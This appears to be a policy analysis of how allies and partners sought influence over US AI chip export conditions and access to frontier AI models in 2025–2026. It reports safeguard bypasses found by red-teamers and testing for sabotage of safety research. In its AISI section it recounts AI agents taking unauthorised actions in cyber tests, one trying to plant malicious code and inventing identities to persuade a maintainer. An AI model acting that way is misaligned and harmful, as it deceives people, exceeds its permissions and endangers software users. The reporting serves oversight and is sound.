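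Another senator, Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego, then said the MATCH Act was too broad, needed amending and might slip to 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology site IO+ that cites Politico. He still expected enough support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. As of December 8, Congress had not voted. It aims to pass the defence bill before the end of the year, and the current Congress ends on January 3. If the MATCH Act is not included in that bill, its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

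A delay would suit the Dutch, but it would be hard to show that they caused it. ASML's American arm lists an address in Chandler, Arizona, and Intel and TSMC both have large factories in the state that depend on ASML's machines. Gallego therefore has constituents with their own reasons to want a narrower bill. If ASML or the Dutch embassy helped shape his view, this would be the kind of cross-border coalition that Risse-Kappen described. But he may have reached the same view by listening to Arizona employers.

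Neither party sided with the Dutch. The House bill's original cosponsors were five Republicans and five Democrats, according to MeriTalk, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, supports the Senate version. In 2019 and 2023 the Netherlands dealt with administrations that needed its cooperation and had reason to settle for most, rather than all, of what they wanted from it. Members of Congress don't have to manage the alliance afterward, and they answer to voters and companies who see a Dutch firm selling what an American firm may not.

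The bill's final wording will be better evidence of Dutch influence than the date of the vote. American toolmakers would probably welcome a bill that bound their foreign competitors, and could accept a narrower list of machines. They have little reason to care whether Dutch or American officials issue ASML's licences. If Congress drops the power to impose American controls on an unwilling ally, it will have made a change that the Dutch government wanted and few American companies had reason to request.

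## Who sets the security conditions on chip exports

The Dutch government had leverage because the Netherlands makes a machine that nobody else does. Countries that want large numbers of American AI chips seldom have comparable leverage, although some have money, spare electricity and land for data centres. Washington lets them buy the chips if the buyer or its government accepts certain safeguards, known as security conditions. These countries can influence how some of the world's largest data centres will run if they help write the conditions, rather than only accepting Washington's terms as customers.

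### What an approved buyer had to accept

BIS published a detailed set of conditions in the diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule built on an October 2024 scheme that let vetted data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Approval under that scheme could involve assurances from the host government and on-site reviews, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

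The January rule offered companies from the United States and the 18 favoured countries universal status, which let them build data centres across most of the world. Companies from the capped countries could apply for national status, one country at a time. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that BIS limited companies with national status to clusters about 12 months behind those it expected the most advanced models to need.

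The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions in an appendix to the rule. "Chinese" in this summary also covers Macau and the other places under a US arms embargo:

- **Buildings and networks.** Data centres had to meet the security standard that Washington sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
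- **Staff.** Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could enter unescorted. People who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting.
- **Equipment and ownership.** The buyer had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment. It had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and nearly all Chinese stakes in its own business.
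- **Customers.** The buyer had to check who was using its chips and could not transfer them to Chinese entities. It also needed permission to train the largest closed models for a customer from outside the favoured group, though it could sell such customers access to finished models.
- **Reporting.** Twice a year the buyer had to account for its advanced chips, site by site. It had to keep records for five years and open them to BIS.
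- **Government assurances.** A company from a capped country could get national status only if its government had an arrangement with Washington. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

Washington would also have controlled the compliance checks. A data centre in Lisbon would have had to hire an auditor accredited by the US government to confirm each year that it met American standards. The arrangement between governments gave partners one obvious opportunity to ask for different terms, but BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it.

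Even companies from the favoured countries faced limits on where they could keep their chips. A Japanese company with universal status and a million identical chips could have kept at most 250,000 of them outside the favoured group, and at most 70,000 in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists "keeping frontier training at home" among the aims. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such limits in American export regulations, and expected the security terms to push capped countries towards American technical standards and a policy on China similar to Washington's.

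The conditions outlasted the policy and were still in the federal code in August 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows. Some also reappeared in the Trump administration's deals with the Gulf states.

### The terms for the United Arab Emirates

The UAE began adjusting to American demands before the diffusion rule existed. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, started replacing its Huawei equipment in 2023 and then sold its investments in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that set standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes these standards as binding. The companies consulted both governments on them, but the embassy particularly credits direct input from American lawmakers and security officials.

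The two governments agreed on a wider framework in May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* announces a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which must meet "robust US security standards". The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

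Money and energy were a large part of what the UAE offered. It pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. This promise has much the same effect as the Biden administration's location limit on American companies, since it puts at least half of the new capacity in the United States. The Trump administration kept that ratio and got a foreign government to pay for the American share.

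In return the UAE gained a large allowance of chips and a promise of smoother approval for its investments in the United States. G42 is to receive 20% of the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE may reportedly import, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. Most of the rest would go to American companies operating there, according to reports in 2025.

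The UAE received its chips slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42, about a third of the company's reported yearly share. That was still more than the old cap would have allowed the country over three years. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not specify them.

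The framework had called for a joint working group within 30 days to carry out the deal, but the group's first interagency meeting took place on March 26, 2026, more than ten months later. By then, Washington had already attached conditions to the first large approval. Officials did talk in the meantime. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) says the approval followed "sustained engagement" between the governments.

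### What the UAE added

The UAE's best claim to have helped write the security conditions is G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls. The UAE's ambassador announced it in May 2025 as part of a global benchmark for protecting American technology (Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). At the March meeting, both sides described its security requirements as jointly agreed. But the standard they cited, NIST SP 800-53, is an American agency's catalogue of controls, which BIS had already required in January 2025.

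G42 has gone further than the January rule in one respect. BIS had asked only for chip counts twice a year, but G42 is piloting a "common operating picture", a system that uses cryptography to track the work its chips do and show American partners in real time who is using them. So the term the UAE most visibly helped to change became stricter for the UAE itself.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, calls the tracking system voluntary, and no law required G42 to build it. But G42 had a strong reason to do so, because Washington promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports. Tracking may not remain voluntary. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* recommends making chip trackers a formal part of the rules between the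 two countries.

G42 may still gain some influence over how the conditions work by designing the system, even though the underlying standard is American. According to Middle East AI News, the company is developing its environment for use across Pax Silica. If Washington later asks other members to adopt it, treaty allies will have to follow practical details that a company from a partner state worked out.

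In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category with favourable export terms that includes most close US allies. Emirati buyers still have less freedom than German ones, because Washington trusts the governments of most A:5 countries but checks each company in the UAE. Only companies it has vetted and listed can receive certain advanced chips without a licence, according to Conventus Law. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that the UAE belongs to none of the four main international export control groups.

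Around the beginning of July, Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, asked for a larger role, telling Axios that it was "very important" to include trusted and strategic partners in the process so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". He had just attended the second Pax Silica summit and was discussing American limits on access to AI models, but his argument applies equally to chips. In March, UAE officials had said they wanted to align with American technology and standards while protecting their country's sovereign decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

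Few foreign governments had better access to American officials on chip exports than the UAE, yet Sharaf still had to ask. BIS announced the upgrade about ten days later. It made chips easier to get for the companies on the list, but Washington decides which companies are on it.

### Saudi Arabia, and what a similar offer bought

Saudi Arabia also has capital and cheap energy. In November 2025 its state-backed AI company, Humain, received approval for the same number of chips as G42, on the same published conditions. That week Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised his country's pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. No public evidence suggests that the Saudis changed any of the security conditions.

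Money and energy don't easily explain why the July 2026 upgrade covered only the UAE, since Saudi Arabia offered both. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American national security, including in Operation Epic Fury, the military campaign against Iran. BIS also mentions trade and the technology framework, and suggests that having an American export control officer in the UAE reduces the risk of diversion (Morrison Foerster, *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*).

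An agency that controls exports for security reasons will prefer to cite security, so its account may understate the role of investment. But the comparison with Saudi Arabia suggests that G42's earlier break with Chinese suppliers and the UAE's military cooperation also mattered. Formal status explains less, because Major Defense Partner status doesn't by itself permit any export, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes, and Trump had announced in November 2025 that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally.

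### Agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

The treaty allies' technology agreements dealt with matters other than security conditions on chip exports. Britain signed a memorandum with the United States in September 2025 covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, including cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain that week, so much of the money went in the opposite direction from the Gulf deals.

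The memorandum on Britain's technology partnership with the United States isn't legally binding, and it made cooperation depend on progress in a separate trade deal. That condition let Washington suspend the partnership three months later over trade.

Japan and South Korea signed similar agreements in October 2025, which promised cooperation on AI exports, standards and the protection of sensitive technology. Japan had also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion, mainly in exchange for lower tariffs. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership* (2025), a law firm's analysis, calls many of the understandings from Trump's Asian trip that month nonbinding. It also says the administration wanted both countries to align with AI standards and export controls "defined by the US".

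None of the three allies is known to have changed a chip security condition, and they had little reason to try, because the US government had stopped enforcing the only rule that would have required a general licence for their purchases. In the same week that South Korea signed its agreement, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. That was over seven times the number in G42's first large approval, and Seoul did not have to let American officials monitor the chips in real time.

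### Who chooses the packages in the AI exports programme

The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 to sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. Groups of companies propose packages, which the department reviews with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. Companies with winning proposals get help from American diplomats and a government group that promotes exports.

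Like anyone else, foreign governments could comment on the programme's design until late November 2025. Mintz describes no role for them in the selection, but as the intended buyers they can refuse a package or bargain with the sellers over price and services. A buyer with a large budget may well get a better package by bargaining, though it is much less likely to get a different security rule, because the sellers have to follow American export law themselves.

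### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a forum where allies and partners could write common security conditions. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UAE, Qatar, India, Greece, Sweden, Finland, Norway and the Philippines joined over the following months. Ten more countries signed at the June summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Pax Silica Declaration*, and the European Commission signed for the EU.

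Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in the group at the time, although Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* reports that Taiwan had taken part without signing. Canada, a treaty ally with its own frontier research tradition, was not in the group.

The declaration is not legally binding. The Korea Times (2025) quotes it as saying that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology. They also agree on the need to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". An Australian minister could cite the promise of access to American officials, but could not use it to compel BIS to issue a licence. In remarks at the Hudson Institute (*Pax Silica*), Helberg said one American goal was to make "American-led systems" the global default,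 which would limit partners to a contributing role.

Ten members went further on November 15, 2026, when they signed a declaration in San Francisco. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE listed the technologies and infrastructure they would protect, including manufacturing know-how, ports and energy networks. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The security group could give partners the role Sharaf asked for, if it is allowed to draft standards before American agencies adopt them.

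So far the working groups are a proposal. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how members will carry out their commitments. The State Department had said it intended to give $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times couldn't establish how much of that the department had spent.

Membership of Pax Silica gave Singapore little protection from US chip controls. Singapore had belonged to the group from the start, but the day after it signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS filed the rule that put it on the new licence list for advanced chips. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, issues export rules. American officials may have told Singapore's government about the rule in advance, or even discussed the terms with it. Either way, signing a common declaration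 on security didn't persuade Washington to trust Singapore's own controls.

### Whether capital and energy beat a treaty

Rich partners now do better than some treaty allies, but only on some terms. Polish companies can generally buy chips without a licence, while a company in the UAE needs a place on an American list to do the same. Unlike Poland, the UAE has also promised to match its data centres with equal ones in the United States. Rich partners' advantage looked clearer in the first half of 2025, when BIS planned to cap Poland's purchases and Washington then offered the UAE far more chips than the cap allowed, but the cap never took effect.

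The UAE can raise licensing problems in a working group that includes five American departments and the White House science office. Poland has no similar group for chips. This access is very useful to a country with licensing problems, but most treaty allies have fewer of them.

The comparison with Thailand supports the claim much better. Washington worried that chips in either country might end up serving Chinese users. Thailand had a defence treaty and the UAE did not, yet in 2026 BIS eased the rules for the UAE and tightened them for Thailand. The UAE had paid for monitoring, moved its main AI company away from Chinese suppliers and promised enormous investment. Thailand had agreed to cooperate on critical minerals, but there is no public record of it making an offer on that scale. The UAE's wealth allowed it to reduce the risk that worried Washington and to make the effort worthwhile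 for American companies.

Allies can also offer sites, but democracies may find that harder. The Philippines, a treaty ally and Pax Silica member, is the proposed site of a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting it in November 2026, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*. The Philippine government has to consider those voters before it offers Washington more land, whereas Abu Dhabi's rulers could commit ten square miles to their campus without facing an election.

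## Allied requests for access to American models in 2026

In 2026 American officials began to decide who abroad could use or test finished AI models, as well as who could buy chips. Britain contested two of these decisions. In June it reportedly sought an exemption from an order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and Washington refused. In the autumn it wanted its AI Security Institute (AISI) to resume receiving new models before release, and Washington appears to have agreed. Britain made both requests within four months, largely over Anthropic's models.

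### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations in Project Glasswing, which gives vetted defenders access to models that are good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better than every other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting such flaws.

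Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

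The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that weaker models already on the market could do the same things. It warned that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. The company said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

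The order's legal basis was uncertain. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the order's reference to "emerging and foundational technologies", a category from the 2018 export control act. But according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, export specialists told Reuters that the legal footing was shaky because customers use a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad. BIS's long-standing position on remote computing supported their view. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

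### What Britain asked for

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials thought they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for one ally.

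Britain received no exemption, and its government denied having sought one. The newspaper report and the denial may both be partly true. British officials could have asked Washington to restore access generally, or to let Britain in along with others, and an American source could have described this to the newspaper as a plea for special treatment. In that case, "zero chance" would have been a reply to a narrower request than the one Britain had made.

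Britain had a fair claim to access to Fable 5. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), American officials and private testers had together spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before launch. British hospitals, banks and government researchers had also built the model into their work, then lost access to it without warning. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, pointed out that drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now used the most capable models, so the order affected an ally's defence.

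A carve-out might not have restored access to Fable 5 for most British users, because Anthropic couldn't tell them from other foreigners. The company could probably have served institutions it knew by name, such as a ministry or a hospital.

The order's purpose may also have ruled out exemptions. City AM relays reports that officials originally wanted to make Anthropic withdraw both models while they assessed the danger, and had not set out to punish Britain or Europe. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. If those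 reports are right, Britain was asking for relief from a measure aimed at an American company, and granting it would have eased the pressure on the company.

### Talks about "trusted partners"

Other allies made a broader request at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources on a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, from the ban. Several delegates raised it with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. The diplomats expected no public statement on it.

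French President Emmanuel Macron took up the idea on June 17 in talks with other leaders and with technology executives. A diplomat familiar with his thinking told Bloomberg that he planned to push for European access (*Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned at the summit against depending on a single provider, but Macron still sought a way to keep using the American models.

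The scheme would have been easier to run than a national exemption, since a developer can identify an organisation far more easily than it can check every user's passport. It would also have caused less resentment, because it favoured a group of allies rather than Britain alone. But according to RUSI, the leaders and executives did not discuss the order when they met at the summit, and the meeting was inconclusive. The conversations with Lutnick led to no announcement either.

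A roughly similar scheme did exist, but Anthropic had designed it. On June 2, ten days before the order, the company had announced that it would widen access to Mythos, including to European organisations. After the order ended, Axios reported that the company and the administration were continuing with Glasswing, which Anthropic had said would reach 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The European Commission was still hoping for access. Its spokesman said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Allied organisations therefore stood to gain about the same access that Anthropic had already planned to give them, but the company now coordinated the expansion with the US government.

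### How the order ended

Washington relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it sent Anthropic a letter allowing the company to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but for the time being Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations.

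In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

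Anthropic also promised to give chosen US agencies earlier access to any future model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It would assign staff to work with the agencies, supply computing power for their research and tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, but Anthropic presented part of it as new. It did not mention allied governments in these promises, though it hoped its plans might become a template for global coordination.

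### Whose pressure mattered in June

Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A commerce secretary would be unlikely to credit foreign lobbying in any case, but the sequence of events supports his explanation. The lifting followed new safeguards and commitments that officials could cite, and allied governments are not known to have contributed to either.

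Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Bove notes that the company relied on federal contracts and had just filed to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Investors would be wary of a company whose main products the government could switch off. The administration also had reasons to settle, because it had cut hundreds of millions of people off from a commercial product.

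More than 80 security professionals, from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, put more pressure on Washington by signing an open letter asking the government to drop the curbs. They argued that the order kept defenders from finding and fixing flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only a small advance on rivals, including a Chinese one that anyone could download. The first relief, on June 26, went to the kind of American organisations the signatories had in mind, which suggests the letter may have helped. But federal agencies also received relief, and they may have argued for access inside the government.

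The allies' lobbying fits the timing much less well. Most of the publicly known lobbying took place between June 13 and 17. The order then stayed in force for almost two more weeks, and when Washington first relaxed it, only Americans benefited. If officials had been trying to calm allied governments, they could have put a few British or French institutions on the list of more than 100. Allied complaints may have added to a general sense that American companies were losing customers because of the order, but there is no sign that the complaints were decisive.

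A technical limitation probably helped the allies more. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so an order against foreigners also cut off American customers, who then wanted the same thing as the allies. This may not happen again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off American citizens, and the allies would then have much less American support.

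### What AISI does with early access

The second dispute was about access for testers rather than customers. Britain set up AISI in 2023, after it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Leading developers voluntarily let the institute test their models before release, but it has no legal power to demand a model or to stop the release of one it has tested. In 2024, the British and American governments agreed to develop methods for evaluating models together and planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*.

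The fullest account of the work comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes access to its systems at several stages of development, in versions ranging from one with no protection to one with every safeguard in place. Testers could first learn which attacks worked on the unprotected model and then refine them against stronger defences. They could also see internal documents and the safeguards' scores for each request, so they could tell how close an attack had come to succeeding. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers.

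Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protected the models. They found several weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed many of them individually. One discovery was more serious because it gave testers a general way to get harmful answers that the classifiers didn't detect. Anthropic redesigned the architecture of its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness.

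Anthropic credits CAISI and AISI jointly, so it isn't clear how much the British testers found on their own. The company also has an interest in showing that its cooperation with governments works. Still, developers rarely admit that outsiders broke their defences badly enough to require a redesign, so Anthropic's admission makes its account more believable.

UK AISI also studies what models do when nobody is trying to misuse them. It says it tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage AI safety research. It also says that its cyber evaluation of Mythos Preview found significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, and that it has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use such models.

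Early access matters because a developer can change its safeguards most easily before launch. AISI can still find problems after launch, but by then attackers may have found them too, and customers depend on the product. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) makes the same point about what the institute lost in September.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

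Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and gave it only to selected American organisations. Britain's AISI did not get to test it before the launch. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some in Britain feared Washington would become the only government to review frontier AI.

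Washington had been expanding its role in the release of new models all year. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview models above a classified threshold before any other "trusted partner". In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations got the newest models, although a White House official said it did not approve private companies' releases (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That month the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced AI.

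American pressure is therefore one plausible reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said at the launch that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to other American and foreign partners. But Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations after a government review, and Ticong points out that AISI was still able to test it.

Anthropic may have had its own reason. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards.

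Anthropic admitted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It described these measures in a post on August 31, the day before it launched Mythos 5.1. If AISI did not yet meet the new requirements, Anthropic might have withheld the model even without hearing from Washington. The company has not explained its decision, and both the requirements and Washington could have influenced it.

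OpenAI was still cooperating at this point. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release in early September. So either no general American ban on British testing was in effect, or OpenAI had satisfied Washington first.

### The White House request

The American role became public on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

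A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that officials wanted to make sure US systems were safe before partners received the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also relays this reason. This reasoning makes sense for models that can find software flaws, because whoever gets one first can look for weaknesses in other people's networks before the owners fix them. The second reason was "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

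Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with these launches. A request that American agencies test first does not forbid British testing, but if the Americans finish only shortly before launch, or after it, the order can still shut AISI out of the weeks when its findings are most useful. Such a request can also leave room for British testing, which may be how AISI came to test GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier.

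The request had no stated legal force, but refusing it would have been risky. According to Sina Finance (2026), a Chinese news service summarising the Politico report, the companies had to choose between turning away a testing body that used to get privileged early access and angering the White House. Anthropic had already had one shutdown that year. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites Politico as reporting that neither company objected.

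### The reversal reported on October 11

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its ban on developers giving AISI their models before release. The newspaper credited lobbying by Narayan, who had kept the AI brief under Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays that Narayan worked behind the scenes and that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

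According to press reports, the White House pressed the companies, the companies complied, and a British minister then pressed the White House until it withdrew its request. Politico's American sources and the British official who spoke to Bloomberg support the first part of this account well. The last part rests on a single Telegraph article. Reuters attributed the claim to the Telegraph, and Butcher and Kommersant relied on the same article. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), The Straits Times' version of the Reuters story, says that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to questions.

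The evidence that lobbying caused the change is weaker than the evidence that the change happened. People close to a minister have an interest in crediting him, and the story appeared the day before Narayan was due to give a speech on AI security in London. None of the reports describes what he offered or whom he persuaded. Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations on September 22, but no public record shows whether they discussed AISI.

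The reports also describe a permission but name no model that AISI had tested under it. To show that the old practice had resumed, AISI or a developer would have to confirm that the institute tested a particular new model before its release. An AISI evaluation of a model already on sale would show continued cooperation, but not when the institute got the model. The autumn request is therefore classed as apparently granted, while the June request clearly failed.

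The change may have other explanations. The September request was to last only until American agencies had tested the new models, and they may have finished testing. The administration was also becoming more interested in oversight. On October 9, two days before the report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Officials who wanted more information about dangerous models had less reason to turn away a foreign institute that produced it.

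Britain is the only party publicly known to have pushed for the change, which makes the case unusual. American companies had also fought the diffusion rule, and Anthropic wanted the June order lifted as much as Britain did. In September, however, the two developers reportedly went along with the White House. They may have argued for AISI in private, since an outside test can find flaws and reassure customers. CAISI's staff, who had worked with AISI for years, may also have wanted it back.

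### Why the answers differed

An exemption for Britain in June would have put it ahead of Germany, Japan and Canada, giving them all grounds to ask for the same. In the autumn Britain wanted to regain access it had already had, and no other ally is known to have been asking for the same access then. Washington could therefore agree without inviting many similar requests.

Restoring Fable 5 to Britain would also have given millions of people a model whose safeguards American officials distrusted, whereas AISI is a single government body whose job is to find holes in safeguards. It was one of the few foreign organisations whose access could reduce the risk of somebody getting around a model's protections.

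That is also the best account of what Britain could offer. Britain pays for testers who help find weaknesses in products that Americans use. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes Britain's AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The redesign of Anthropic's safeguards protected American customers as much as British ones. Washington has its own testers in CAISI, so it could manage without the British ones, but a second team may catch what the first misses. This gives Britain a little leverage, though much less than the Netherlands gets from ASML's lithography machines, because the United States could build up CAISI faster than it could replace ASML.

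AISI's usefulness can't fully explain why Washington restored its access. The institute was equally useful on September 24, when the White House wanted it to wait, and it had helped test Fable 5 shortly before the June order. The executive order of June 2 may explain more, because it reserved the first look at new models for the United States and allowed for trusted partners after that. Washington could let AISI back in and still go first. The October reports don't make clear whether American agencies still do. If they do, Britain has regained its access, but the American priority that led to its loss remains in place.

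Britain's methods may have mattered as well. In June the request became public within days, during a dispute between the administration and Anthropic, and giving way would have made the president look weak. In the autumn Narayan reportedly lobbied in private. Loyalty coercion, as Spindel describes it, depends on an audience, so if private lobbying worked here, it worked in some other way. But the two cases differ in too many respects to establish which difference was decisive.

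### How secure the access is

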